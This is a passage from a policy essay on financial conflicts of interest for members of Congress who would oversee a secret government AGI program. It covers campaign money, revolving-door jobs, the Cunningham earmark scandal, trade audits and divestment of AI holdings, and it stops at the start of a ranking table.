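Donors usually give to people who already agree with them. A chipmaker may support a senator because the senator favors chip subsidies, so donations and votes could match even if no donation changed a vote. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes. In about three of every four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donors' interests. In their own analysis, most of the apparent effect disappeared once they accounted for legislators' parties, districts and general views.

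They also asked why companies give so little if policy is for sale. Fouirnaies and Hall report that about 95 percent of publicly traded US companies have never made a campaign contribution. That would be very hard to explain if $10,000 could reliably buy a million-dollar contract.

*Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from share prices. It compared companies whose favored candidates had barely won with those whose candidates had barely lost, and found no sign that backing a winner made a company noticeably more valuable. Normal movements in share prices could still hide a small benefit, especially for a huge company with many other ways to influence the government.

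Campaign money may affect how hard legislators work more than how they vote. *Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990) examined members' work on three bills in three House committees. Interest-group money had little effect on votes but was associated with more effort from members who already leaned the group's way. These members spoke more, offered more amendments and negotiated more behind the scenes. The study is old and covers only three bills, and donors may have picked members who were going to work hard anyway. But a supplier would want a friendly overseer's time and attention, and money that makes a program's supporters more active could weaken its oversight without changing anyone's mind.

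### Which limits does the Constitution allow?

The Supreme Court treats giving money to a candidate differently from spending it independently. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it upheld limits on contributions but struck down limits on spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) it allowed companies to spend their own money on independent election messages, and a lower court soon ruled that groups making only such messages could accept unlimited donations. Congress can therefore cap an executive's donation to a legislator who oversees AI programs at $3,500, and probably lower, but not the executive's donation to a super PAC that supports that legislator.

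The Court also allows limits only to prevent people from exchanging money for official acts or appearing to do so. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Citizens United*, "Ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption." Kalla and Broockman's finding, however troubling, would not justify a new limit by itself.

Congress has more room to limit donations from government contractors, because a contract is an obvious thing to trade for a donation. Federal courts have accepted limits that go beyond the contractor itself. In *Green Party of Connecticut v. Garfield* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a state ban on contributions by contractors' senior people and their spouses and dependent children, but it rejected a similar ban on contributions by lobbyists. A federal law that barred contractors' top executives from giving directly to the legislators who oversee them would probably survive a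 court challenge, but it would probably fail if it also barred them from giving to super PACs.

The Court has required someone to step aside because of a supporter's huge independent spending, but only a judge. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), a coal executive had spent $3 million to help elect a West Virginia judge after a jury returned a $50 million verdict against his company but before the company appealed. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that the judge could not hear the appeal. Litigants have a right to a fair tribunal, but nobody has a similar right to an impartial legislator. Making legislators step aside because of their supporters' spending would also raise the concern Kennedy expressed in *Carrigan*.

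### A pay-to-play rule for suppliers

The SEC has a rule for a similar problem in public pension funds. States and cities hire investment advisers to manage billions of dollars in these funds, and advisers used to give money to the politicians who helped choose them. Under the rule, adopted in 2010, an adviser whose executives or sales staff give to such a politician cannot collect fees from that government's fund for two years. The rule exempts gifts of up to $350 per election to a politician the donor can vote for, and up to $150 to any other.

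The SEC's rule on political contributions is easy to enforce because nobody has to prove that the donor wanted anything. In 2024 the SEC fined Wayzata Investment Partners $60,000 after someone at the firm gave $4,000 to a Minnesota candidate, without alleging that the gift had influenced any investment. The rule also covers executives, whom the federal ban on contributions by contractors does not. Courts have repeatedly upheld rules of this kind, according to *5 Political Law Issues for Government Contractors in this Election Year* (2020), and the National Law Review notes that some states and cities apply such rules to contractors' officers and staff.

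The penalty would not work for an AGI project. A pension fund can choose among thousands of advisers, so it can manage without one of them for two years. Suppose a vice president at the program's main chipmaker gave $1,000 to the committee's chair, and the program had planned to buy $2 billion of the company's chips over the next two years. The company would refuse to supply them unpaid, so enforcing the penalty would leave the program without chips. The government would almost certainly grant an exemption instead, and every supplier would know that in advance.

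A fine the government was willing to impose would be a better deterrent. Congress could make a supplier pay 100 times the value of any banned gift by its senior staff, so a $1,000 gift would cost it $100,000. It could also require the overseer to return the money. The ban would have to cover gifts to anyone running for an overseer's seat, because in *Davis v. FEC* (2008) the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave opponents in the same race different contribution limits.

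Even with these changes, the rule would not cover most of the AI campaign money in 2026. The SEC's rule concerns gifts to officials and generally does not count a donation to a truly independent super PAC. A version for AI suppliers would stop Greg Brockman from giving an overseer $3,500, but he could still give the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million. A rule could require suppliers to tell the committee about such gifts by their executives and name the overseers who benefited. Courts have usually been more willing to uphold disclosure requirements than limits.

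### Cooling-off periods

Former members of Congress must wait before they lobby their old colleagues:

| Former position | Whom they may not lobby | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Senator | Anyone in Congress | Two years |
| Representative | Anyone in Congress | One year |
| Senior Senate aide | Anyone in the Senate | One year |
| Senior House aide | Their former office or committee | One year |

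The wait does not stop anyone from taking a job. A former overseer can join a chipmaker's board the day after leaving Congress, or advise its lobbyists on whom to call and what to say. They can also personally lobby the executive branch, which would choose the program's suppliers, so a ban on calling senators does little to hinder someone who wants to sell chips to the Energy Department.

The federal cooling-off rule also allows former senators to lobby state and local officials. Kyrsten Sinema left the Senate in January 2025 and may not lobby Congress until January 2027, but in October 2025 she urged officials in Chandler, Arizona, to support a proposed AI data center.

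Board seats are a large part of what members can earn after leaving office. *Capitol Gains* (Palmer and Schneer, 2016) found that almost half of former senators and governors later served on the board of at least one publicly traded company. The average pay was more than $250,000 a year, over six times the $40,000 that the shareholder in the earlier example would lose from a cut to the chip order.

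### Negotiating for the next job

The STOCK Act requires members of Congress to tell their ethics committee within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job. They must also step aside from any matter in which the possible job creates a conflict of interest or the appearance of one. Senators may not negotiate for a lobbying job until voters have elected their successor.

The rules on job negotiations are stricter than the rules on shares. A representative who is discussing a job with Nvidia must stay out of the committee's decision on Nvidia's chips, while a colleague who owns $500,000 of Nvidia shares can vote on it. Congress seems to have accepted that recusal is practical when the conflict is a future salary.

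House members have to report talks about a future job only once actual negotiations begin. The House Ethics Committee's guidance describes these as communications in which both sides are actively interested in reaching an agreement, and it excludes exploratory talks. If a supplier's chief executive tells an overseer over dinner to get in touch after retiring, neither has to report it. An ambitious overseer may favor the supplier in hope of a job even without that invitation. The House also keeps the notice of negotiations confidential unless the member steps aside from a matter, so outsiders can rarely check whether a member should have stepped aside.

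Billy Tauzin is the best-known case of a legislator whose next job looked like a reward. As chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, he helped write the 2003 law that added drug coverage to Medicare and barred the government from negotiating prices with drug companies. A year later he agreed to run the drug industry's main lobbying group, reportedly for about $2 million a year. Tauzin denied that the job was connected to the law, and many Republicans who got no such job also supported it.

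The evidence about one Pentagon official is much clearer. In 2002, Darleen Druyun was negotiating a deal with Boeing for Air Force tanker planes while discussing a job there. Her daughter, who worked at Boeing, had emailed its chief financial officer to help arrange the job. Druyun later admitted she had agreed to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to her future employer. In 2004 a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison. Investigators could use the emails, but if a member of Congress had made similar decisions in committee, the Speech or Debate Clause might have kept much of the evidence from them.

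### What are connections worth?

Companies hire former officials partly for their expertise and partly for their connections. To separate the two, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress changed when that member left office. A former aide who had worked on defense budgets would know just as much about them after the member left, but would have lost a powerful contact.

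Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year, when the senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasted at least three years. Since the lobbyists' expertise didn't change, most of the drop must reflect the lost connection. The loss was larger when the departing politician had sat on a powerful committee.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) found in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* that lobbyists tend to change subjects when a politician they know moves to a different committee. If a senator moves from a health committee to one that oversees AI, some of the senator's lobbyist friends will probably start working for AI companies. Those companies would have little use for expertise in health policy, so they are presumably paying for the friendship.

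The finding gives suppliers a reason to hire people who know the overseers, including former aides, but it does not show that overseers or aides make worse decisions because they hope for such a job. Shepherd and You (2020), in *Exit Strategy*, looked for effects before aides left. Members whose aides later became lobbyists got more legislation through, especially in those aides' last term, and sponsored more bills on health and commerce, major subjects for lobbying firms. The aides may have been advertising their skills to future employers, or they may have been more talented, since talented aides get more done and also get better job offers. Even if aides worked harder to win a job, the extra work does not in itself harm the public.

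Congress could use a stronger rule that already applies to some executive-branch officials. Under the Procurement Integrity Act, an official who had a leading role in a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from that contractor for one year. The ban covers consulting and board seats as well as lobbying, and investigators only have to find the payment. Applying the same rule to overseers in Congress would prevent them from being paid during that year, but a contractor could still promise a job that starts afterward.

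## What changes when the program is secret?

Journalists and watchdog groups usually find suspicious trades by comparing the date a member bought or sold shares with the date of a public event that moved the price. A secret program hides the event but not what members own, so a ban on holding certain shares is much easier to enforce than a ban on trading on inside information.

### Matching a trade to an event

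Suppose a member sells chipmaker shares on March 3. On March 20 the Energy Department announces that it will buy fewer chips, and the shares fall 8 percent. A reporter who reads the member's trade report in April can look up the announcement and learn from the committee's calendar that department officials briefed the committee on March 1. The timing would give investigators a reason to ask for brokerage records, though it would not prove that the member traded on the briefing.

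If the program is classified, the reporter has only the trade:

| What the reporter needs to know | Public program | Secret program |
|---|---|---|
| What the member traded, and when | Trade report | Trade report |
| When the member heard the news | Committee calendar | Classified |
| What the news was | Agency announcement | Classified |
| What it did to the share price | Price on the day of the announcement | Perhaps a move months later, with no stated cause |

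Outsiders need public contracts even to spot a simple conflict of interest. Political Wire's *Top Defense Official Purchased Stock in Defense Firm* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun story about Kirsten Davies, who advises the defense secretary on information technology. About six months into the job, she bought shares in two companies that her department pays for services. The purchases don't show that she misused any information, but the newspaper could question them only because it knew whom the department pays.

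To check a ban on holding shares, someone needs to know what the household owns and which companies the ban covers. If both are public, any voter can compare them without knowing when a briefing took place or what anyone said. The check fails if the shares are in someone else's account, as in Lee Choon-suak's case in South Korea.

### Duke Cunningham's earmarks

Representative Randy "Duke" Cunningham, a California Republican, used classified spending to reward defense contractors who bribed him. He pleaded guilty in November 2005 to taking $2.4 million in bribes. His sentence of eight years and four months was the longest any member of Congress had received, according to Nieman Reports.

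Cunningham sat on both the House Intelligence Committee, which authorizes spending on spy agencies, and the subcommittee that appropriates money for defense. UPI (2006) reported that he put up to $80 million in earmarks (provisions that direct money to a particular project or recipient) into classified intelligence bills for the contractors who were bribing him. The main ones were Mitchell Wade, who owned the company MZM, and Brent Wilkes.

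Secrecy let Cunningham use his seat on each of two committees to help him in the other, even though two committees should catch more abuses than one. In CorpWatch's *US: A View into Political Pork Process*, a former congressional aide described the method, in which a member could get an earmark from the intelligence committee and then tell the appropriators, "It's classified, so I can't talk about it, but it's a good program."

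The sums were also small relative to the budget. The committee oversaw about $40 billion of spending a year, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted by Defense Industry Daily, so $80 million over five years was about 0.04 percent of the total. The committee's chairman told the House in 2006, in a debate printed in the Congressional Record, that any representative could read the classified part of that year's bill under the committee's rules. But a representative who did so would have needed to know which of many obscure programs to ask about.

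### The committee's own review

After Cunningham pleaded guilty, the committee hired an outside lawyer, Michael Stern, to find out how Cunningham had used the committee. Stern finished a 59-page classified report in May 2006 and later wrote a 23-page unclassified version and a five-page summary.

In the 23-page version, which the Los Angeles Times obtained for *Bribe scandal report says panel was used*, committee aides said that Cunningham seemed to care more about who got the money than about what it bought. One senior aide announced funding for a counterintelligence project of Wade's in an email that began "HOOAH! Another $5 million of taxpayer money wasted." By 2005 Wade's funding had reached $25 million. The aides gave in partly because they were afraid of Cunningham, who could use his other seat to block money the intelligence committee wanted. Stern found no evidence that the aides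 knew about the bribes or profited from them.

Cunningham also shared classified budget information with contractors. Wade told an aide he knew there was money for the things he had asked Cunningham to support. A legislator overseeing an AI program could do the same for a chipmaker, whose executives would then know the size of the order before they named a price.

The committee's chairman, Peter Hoekstra, said the review had found no wrongdoing by other members, according to Fox News' *Head of House Intel Panel Levels Partisan Politics Charge*. This is weak reassurance because Stern's terms of employment did not allow him to examine what other members knew or did.

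Hoekstra and the senior Democrat, Jane Harman, also disagreed over whether to subpoena Cunningham. Harman (2006) says in *Harman Releases Statement and Text of Unclassified Cunningham Report* that they had agreed to do it and Hoekstra then changed his mind. Hoekstra said Cunningham had already agreed to cooperate. Harman released the five-page summary on her own in October 2006. Democrats won control of the House the next month, but the committee still refused to publish the longer version. Its new chairman said that the review mainly concerned staff and that the committee had never meant to circulate their names.

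### How reporters found the house

Reporters exposed Cunningham without seeing any classified documents. On June 12, 2005, Copley News Service reported that he had sold his house in Del Mar, California, for $1,675,000 in November 2003. The buyer put it back on the market almost immediately, and it sold after 261 days for $975,000, a loss of $700,000. Property records identified the buyer only as a company named after a street address, but Nevada business records showed that Wade owned it. The story helped win a Pulitzer Prize the following year and is reproduced on the Pulitzer website.

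The reporters also had public totals for MZM's federal contracts, although most of the work was secret. Keith Ashdown of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that tracks federal spending, found no federal contract revenue for the company before 2003 but counted 56 contracts and orders in 2004, worth $68.6 million. Asked which MZM programs he had supported, Cunningham said he could not discuss them because they were "very, very classified."

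His financial disclosure forms did not help, because members do not have to list their homes. MZM was privately held, so it published no accounts. A ban on owning shares would not have stopped him, because he was taking bribes. But the reporters succeeded by looking at the private benefit instead of the official favor, and a ban on holding shares also targets the private benefit. They were also lucky, because the scheme might have gone on for years if Wade had paid in cash instead of buying the house.

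### What companies can keep from investors

A publicly traded company has to tell investors about its business, which limits how long the financial effects of a secret contract can stay hidden. The law makes two main exceptions for national security, both fairly narrow.

Under the first, the U.S. Code lets the head of an agency direct a company in writing not to comply with its duties to keep accurate books and maintain internal financial controls. The directive does not excuse the company from filing its regular reports or permit it to lie in them. It expires after a year unless the agency renews it.

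In 2006 President Bush delegated his authority over these directives to the director of national intelligence. Kopecki (2006), in *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules*, described it as a broad power to excuse companies from their usual disclosure obligations. That description goes further than the text of the law. The White House would not tell her whether any president had used the authority.

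Agencies must send a summary of these directives to the House and Senate intelligence committees every October 1. This is sensible oversight, but it may also give some legislators a yearly document that helps identify secret suppliers.

The second exception keeps classified details out of company filings. The Code of Federal Regulations rule *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* requires a company to leave out classified information and file a statement from a government agency in its place. A similar rule covers the documents a company uses to sell new shares, so it would apply to an AI company that went public while working on a secret program.

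Investors may learn how much money a secret program made or lost without learning what the program was. On July 22, 2025, Lockheed Martin announced a $950 million loss on a classified aircraft program that it did not name. Its shares fell almost 11 percent that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025), though the company also announced large losses on other work. A household with $500,000 of the shares would have lost nearly $55,000.

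A legislator who had heard in June that the program was in trouble could have avoided that loss. Because the July announcement was public, an outsider might later notice a sale in June, but could not find out whether the legislator had been at a briefing. Even a billion-dollar order might not stand out in the total revenue of a company as large as Nvidia, and then there would be no announcement to compare with the trade.

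### Lists and sales that reveal a supplier

Suppose a secret AI program buys from nine companies, and Congress publishes their names as a list of shares that overseers may not own. Eight might be obvious, such as Nvidia and Amazon. If the ninth is a small maker of optical cables, foreign spies will learn from the list where to look, and investors will learn what to buy.

A list that covers whole industries would hide the ninth company among perhaps two hundred others, though members would have to give up more investments. If one name is added by itself, people will guess why, so it would be better to revise the list on fixed dates and add many names at once.

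Congress could instead keep the list secret from everyone but the members concerned. But then the list would be inside information, and anyone who read it could pass the ninth name to a friend. Voters also could not check whether members were obeying it.

Members' sales can also reveal who a supplier is, as could the advance notices required by H.R. 7008. But if every new committee member has to sell any holdings on a broad list, the sales reveal only that the member has joined. If the committee's membership is also secret, the sales would expose it, and only a ban that applies to all of Congress would reveal nothing.

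### Who vets the members?

Members of Congress receive classified information because they were elected. They need no security clearance, as POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* explains, while aides generally do. Aides must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*. Representatives swear an oath not to disclose secrets, but senators do not.

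A background check might have helped with Cunningham. He bought a $2.55 million house with money from Wade, and an investigator might well have asked how he could afford it. But investigators look mainly for signs that someone could become a spy or a target for blackmail, such as heavy debts or foreign ties. An aide with $500,000 of Nvidia shares and no debts might pass easily.

If the executive branch vetted members, a president could use the process to keep critics off the committee that supervises the president's own program. Congress could instead have its own staff review members' finances. That would be less independent, but it would leave the choice of overseers with the legislature.

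Aides with security clearances are not a reliable check on members. A committee's chair decides which of its staff positions need clearances, and aides in a representative's personal office cannot get access to the most tightly controlled intelligence. The people best placed to notice a problem therefore work for the committee they would have to complain about. Cunningham's case suggests that these aides need a way to report problems to someone outside the committee.

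### Investigators without access

An ethics investigator may not be able to find out what a member knew. The House Intelligence Committee can refuse to share its secrets with other representatives, and may limit access at the executive branch's request. For some covert operations, the president can choose to tell only eight leaders of Congress. If one of the eight then sold shares, an investigator might not know that the briefing had taken place.

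Both chambers' ethics committees have specific authority to investigate leaks of intelligence. But a member who only trades on a secret has not leaked it, so the ethics committee would have to rely on its general power over misconduct, which does not guarantee it access to the briefing papers.

Secrets can also weaken a criminal case. Kyle Foggo, once the CIA's third-ranking official, faced charges of steering contracts to Wilkes. Prosecutors warned that he was threatening to expose highly classified programs, according to the journalist Seth Hettena. Foggo then pleaded guilty to a crime with a 20-year maximum sentence, under a deal that limited his prison time to about three years. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to settle, but it is harder to try a defendant who could reveal many secrets.

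Members of the intelligence committees can compare gifts with contracts that no reporter could see. In *Lawmaker warns intelligence contractors' Trump ballroom donations may be scrutinized*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wants to examine whether contractors' donations to the White House ballroom were tied to federal contracts. Members are less likely to investigate each other as thoroughly.

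### An audit by a cleared examiner

Congress could have members' trades reviewed by an examiner who has a security clearance and does not work for the committee. Program staff would log who attended each secret briefing, which companies the news affected, and whether it was good or bad for them. Brokers would send the examiner a record of every trade by members and their spouses. The examiner would flag any trade in an affected company made within a fixed number of days after the briefing and ask the member to explain it.

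Part of this log already exists. When the Senate Intelligence Committee gives classified material to another committee or to a senator who is not a member, its security director must record what the material was and who received it. An audit would need the same record for the Intelligence Committee's own members.

Congress should fix the length of the window in advance, because an examiner who chose it after seeing the trades could make almost any of them look suspicious. The right length is hard to choose. Suppose three of twelve overseers have brokers who each trade a chipmaker's shares once a month, for 36 trades a year, and none of them uses inside information. If the committee hears secret news about the company four times a year, at even intervals, the audit would produce these false alarms:

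| Window after each briefing | Days covered in a year | Innocent trades flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 40 | About 4 |
| 30 days | 120 | About 12 |
| 90 days | 360 | Nearly all 36 |

If one overseer also made a single improper trade, a 30-day window would flag it along with about 12 innocent ones. The examiner could remove about half of the false alarms by ignoring purchases after bad news and sales after good news. That would still leave one improper trade among seven, and the members involved might say that a broker had made each trade without asking them.

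Repeated abuse is easier to see. If a member made 12 randomly timed trades a year, about four would fall in the 30-day windows, and the chance of eight or more would be less than 2 percent. Eight would justify a close look at that member's records but would not prove abuse.

The audit would work far better alongside a ban on holding the shares. Most of the 36 innocent trades would not happen, and any that did would break the ban whether or not the member had received secret information.

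Having the examiner work for Congress would also help, because the Speech or Debate Clause does not stop a chamber from investigating its own members. But the chamber could bury the results, as the intelligence committee did with Stern's report under both parties. A law could require the examiner to publish how many trades the audit flagged, how many members explained them and how many went to the ethics committee, without naming any companies.

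Even a well-run audit would miss a lot. Secret news can stay valuable for a year, so a patient member could wait until day 31 to trade. The audit would also miss corridor conversations, which would not be in the log, and trades in a friend's account, which would not be in the brokers' records. A member who hears about a bigger Nvidia order might buy shares in TSMC, which makes the chips, or in a semiconductor fund, and the examiner would catch this only if the log listed those too. A member who had planned to sell Nvidia shares but keeps them after hearing good news makes no trade for the examiner to find.

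## Which restrictions would matter for overseers of a state AGI project?

The most useful restriction would require overseers and their households to sell their AI investments before the first secret briefing, and bar them from buying more until some time after they leave the committee. It would burden about a dozen households, and investigators could prove a breach from account records. Banning overseers from taking pay from suppliers after they leave the committee would also help. Super PACs would remain a problem, and overseers who hold ordinary index funds would still have a bigger stake in AI than most people would guess.

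Strict rules are workable for a small committee because no legislator has to serve on it. By Sludge's count, about 430 of the 535 members of Congress have no household stake in the AI industry, so party leaders have plenty of people to choose from. A member who refuses to sell their AI holdings can stay in Congress and do other work there.

### Which assets create a conflict?

A simple test is whether an asset would noticeably gain or lose value if the program doubled its budget, changed suppliers or stopped.

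| Asset | How the program could affect it | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers, including foreign ones | It buys processors and memory | Sell |
| AI developers | It buys models and engineering help | Sell |
| Cloud and data-center companies | It rents computing power | Sell |
| Power suppliers | Its data centers need electricity | Sell if data centers are a large part of the business |
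| Stakes in private AI companies, or in venture funds that own them | One contract could multiply their value | Sell, or give up the seat |
| Semiconductor and AI funds | A bigger budget lifts most companies in the fund | Sell |
| Shares a spouse receives from an AI employer | Same as owning the company | Sell, or give up the seat if the spouse can't sell yet |
| Bets that AI shares will fall | They pay off if the program fails | Close |
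| Broad index funds | Little effect from a change of supplier, more from a slowdown | Keep |
| Treasury securities | Almost none | Keep |

Power companies are hard to classify. An ordinary utility sells most of its electricity to homes, hospitals and factories, so one program would barely change its profits. But a company that builds turbines or fuel cells mainly for data centers would profit from the program much as a chipmaker would.

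A threshold based on revenue alone, such as 10 percent of sales from AI, would catch Nvidia but could miss Amazon, which sells so much else but could still win the program's entire cloud contract. A better rule would cover any company that either depends heavily on AI or could plausibly win one of the main contracts.

Employees often have to wait years before they can sell shares they receive as pay. Suppose an overseer's husband works for a cloud company that will give him $200,000 of its shares over the next four years. An 8 percent fall in the price would cost the household $16,000, and the couple couldn't sell early to avoid the loss. Several of the general stock bans would let him keep the shares. That is reasonable for an ordinary member, but an overseer in this position should leave the oversight seat to someone else, and the husband should keep his job.

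Restrictions are even harder to apply to more distant relatives. One House bill, H.R. 3573, covers members' children-in-law, according to the Congressional Research Service. A legislator can't force a son-in-law to sell his shares, but overseers could at least tell an ethics officer about close relatives who work for AI companies or own large stakes in them.

People tend to forget about bets on falling prices, which a ban on owning shares would not cover. Suppose an overseer's wife sells $100,000 of Nvidia shares short, meaning that she borrows the shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. If the price falls 8 percent, she makes $8,000 without owning any Nvidia shares. A legislator who profits from the program's failure would have a reason to exaggerate every problem, even if the same incentive might also lead to tough questions. Two bills, H.R. 4036 and S. 2143, would limit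 short sales. Other bills cover options and similar contracts, which investors can use to make the same bet.

### A public list of AI companies

A published list of the program's real suppliers would expose them. A broad list of AI companies avoids this only if the choice of companies doesn't hint at which ones are suppliers. If program staff wrote the list and padded it with other names, a careful reader might still wonder why it included one obscure maker of optical cables and left out a larger rival.

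It would be safest for people who know nothing about the program to write the list. An ethics office without access to the program's secrets could use company filings and industry directories to list every sizable company that makes advanced chips, trains large models, rents out AI computing or builds data centers. It could publish a new version twice a year. The list could not reveal the program's suppliers, because nobody who worked on it would know who they were.

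Members would have to sell shares in many companies unrelated to the program, which is a fairly minor drawback. A more serious one is that the list would miss unusual suppliers, possibly including the cable maker.

### What remains in a $1 million index fund

Most proposed bans exempt broad funds. The best-known kind tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, and holds each company in proportion to its market value. Equibles' *S&P 500* (2026) gives the weights in one such fund on August 18, 2026. A household with $1 million in that fund would have owned these amounts of eight large companies that make AI chips or run AI businesses:

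| Company | Weight | Amount in a $1 million fund |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.04% | $80,400 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 5.49% | $54,900 |
| Microsoft | 5.41% | $54,100 |
| Amazon | 3.84% | $38,400 |
| Broadcom | 2.72% | $27,200 |
| Meta | 1.80% | $18,000 |
| Micron | 1.60% | $16,000 |
| AMD | 1.19% | $11,900 |
| Total | 30.09% | $300,900 |

A dozen smaller holdings, including Intel, Oracle, the data-center owner Equinix and the power company Constellation, would add about $42,000. So about a third of this "diversified" investment is in companies that might belong on the list.

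These weights change daily. Mauck (2026) put Nvidia at 8.08 percent of a similar fund at the end of August in *You Bought VOO to Own the S&P 500*. Nvidia's share probably shrank in November along with its price. But the index was still very concentrated late that month, with 29 percent of it in the five largest companies, according to figures cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*.

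The household has almost no reason to prefer one supplier in the fund to another. Because the fund holds companies in proportion to their market value, it owns roughly the same fraction of each. If the program moves an order from Nvidia to AMD and Nvidia's shares fall 1 percent, the household loses $804. If AMD, which is about a seventh of Nvidia's size, gains the same amount of market value, its shares rise about 6.8 percent and the household gains $804. In real markets the gain and loss would not match this exactly, and they don't cancel if the company that gets the order is outside the fund, as Samsung and OpenAI are.

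Slowing the whole program could affect all eight companies at once. If a pause made their shares fall 8 percent, the household would lose about $24,000, or 60 percent of what it would lose from the same fall on $500,000 of Nvidia shares. Pausing one program would probably not have such a large effect unless investors took it as a sign of a wider slowdown. A 1 percent fall would cost the household about $3,000. A secret pause might not affect share prices until someone noticed the missing orders.

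AI shares tend to fall together, though. On the morning of November 5, 2026, investors were worried that the Democrats' midterm victory would bring more regulation of AI and data centers. Mauck (2026), in *Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund*, reported that Nvidia fell 5.2 percent, an S&P 500 fund fell 1.8 percent and a semiconductor fund fell 7 percent. A $1 million holding would have lost about $18,000 in the index fund and $70,000 in the semiconductor fund. Nvidia accounted for only about $4,000 of the index fund's loss.

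The same thing happened in reverse when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang later that month. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Nvidia's shares jumped 31 percent and lifted the S&P 500 by 4.7 percent. Even at a weight of 8 percent, Nvidia's rise would have added only about 2.5 percentage points to the index. The rest must have come from gains in other companies' shares.

Because of this concentration, if Congress copied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit on sector funds, which is 25 percent of a fund's assets, it would bar overseers from owning ordinary S&P 500 funds. A limit of 40 percent would allow those funds for now and still exclude semiconductor funds, but Congress might have to raise it if AI companies kept outgrowing the rest of the market.

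### Treasury bonds or a fund without technology shares

Overseers could avoid the remaining conflict by replacing their ordinary index funds too, for example with a fund that tracks the S&P 500 without its technology companies. ProShares (2026) lists 431 holdings in its version and charges 0.09 percent a year. Vanguard (2026) charges 0.03 percent for its ordinary S&P 500 fund, so switching $1 million would cost only $600 more a year.

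Such a fund still holds AI companies despite its name, because the index's compilers do not classify Amazon, Alphabet and Meta as technology companies. They put Amazon with retailers and carmakers, and the other two with media and telephone companies. Technology makes up about a third of the index (US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Sector* (2026) put it at 32 percent in March), so removing it multiplies every other weight by about 1.5. The household would therefore have about $167,000 in the three companies, compared with $111,000 in the ordinary fund.

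| Where the $1 million is | Amount in the eight companies | Loss if all eight fall 8% | Loss if only Nvidia falls 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | $300,900 | $24,100 | $6,400 |
| S&P 500 fund without technology | About $167,000 | About $13,400 | None |
| Treasury securities | None | None | None |

For an overseer choosing between cloud companies, the fund without technology stocks could even be slightly worse. It holds a lot of Amazon and no Microsoft, so if a contract moved from Microsoft to Amazon, the household would gain with no offsetting loss.

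Treasury securities remove the conflict almost completely, but they are expensive for a long-term investor. If shares return 3 percentage points a year more than Treasuries, the household would give up $30,000 a year on average to avoid a possible one-time loss of $24,000. Requiring Treasuries might well deter people from serving. Overseers would also lack the market exposure of ordinary savers, many of whom have retirement money in the same index. Greenblatt, who wants to ban individual shares and sector funds, argues that elected officials should have some exposure to the economy and feel the effects of their policies.

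That argument is slightly weaker for an AGI project than for most legislation. Voters with index funds would also lose money if the program slowed down, but they don't decide whether a worrying test result justifies a pause. Still, the stake is modest for most households, and it seems reasonable to let overseers keep broad funds. Very large holdings might need a cap. A member with $10 million in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $240,000, more than a year's salary, if the eight companies fell 8 percent. The excess could go into Treasuries while the member served.

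### When should overseers sell?

A member's household should sell any prohibited assets before the member learns anything secret. A party leader would name a candidate for the committee, and the candidate would give an ethics office a list of the household's assets. The household would then have perhaps 60 days to sell, and the member would attend no briefings until the ethics office confirmed the sale. This order would prevent the member from using the forced sale as cover for trading on a briefing, and from later being accused of selling because of one.

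This works only if candidates don't know about the program yet. Members who already sit on an intelligence or defense committee may have heard of it, so they should sell in equal amounts on fixed dates. If oversight can't wait 60 days, members with nothing to sell could start immediately.

A deadline can also force people to sell at a bad moment. A household whose Nvidia shares were worth $500,000 at their October 2026 high would have received only $260,000 by selling on November 20, and would have missed a recovery of more than $80,000 on the next trading day. Moving the money straight into an S&P 500 fund would have recovered about $12,000 of that. Spreading the sales over several weeks makes a very low average price less likely.

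Some members will have large taxable gains. Nvidia's shares rose about 1,005 percent in the five years to October 9, 2026, according to Mauck, so shares worth $300,000 that day would have cost about $27,000 five years earlier. Selling them would incur about $65,000 in federal tax at the top rate. Congress could let overseers postpone this tax, as it does for executive-branch officials who have to sell. If three members each deferred $65,000 for ten years, the delay would cost the government about $75,000 in total at 5 percent interest, a trivial amount next to the program's budget. Deferral would also remove the most sympathetic argument against requiring members to sell.

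Overseers can inherit shares or receive them as gifts. South Korea's duty to sell applies again when this happens to an official who has already set up a blind trust, according to the Ministry of Personnel Management. An American overseer who inherited Nvidia shares would already know the program's secrets and could use them to time the sale, so the ethics office should choose the date.

The ban on buying should continue after the member leaves. Otherwise, a former overseer who knows that the government plans to double its chip order next year could buy the chipmaker's shares the day after giving up the seat. The Congressional Research Service describes a resolution, H.Res. 200, that endorses keeping certain investments in a blind trust until 180 days after a member's tenure ends. That is probably too short for a program that plans its data centers years ahead. A year would be safer, or longer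 if the most valuable information is still secret. The burden on the former member would be small, since the household would already have sold its AI shares and could invest in almost anything else.

### Ranking the restrictions

The restrictions below are ranked mainly by how much they limit members' opportunities for personal gain, and then by how easily someone could prove a breach. A rule that depends on what a member knew is not worth much in a secret program. "AI companies" means companies on the public list.

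| Rank | Restriction | Route it closes | Cost to the overseer | Proving a breach | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
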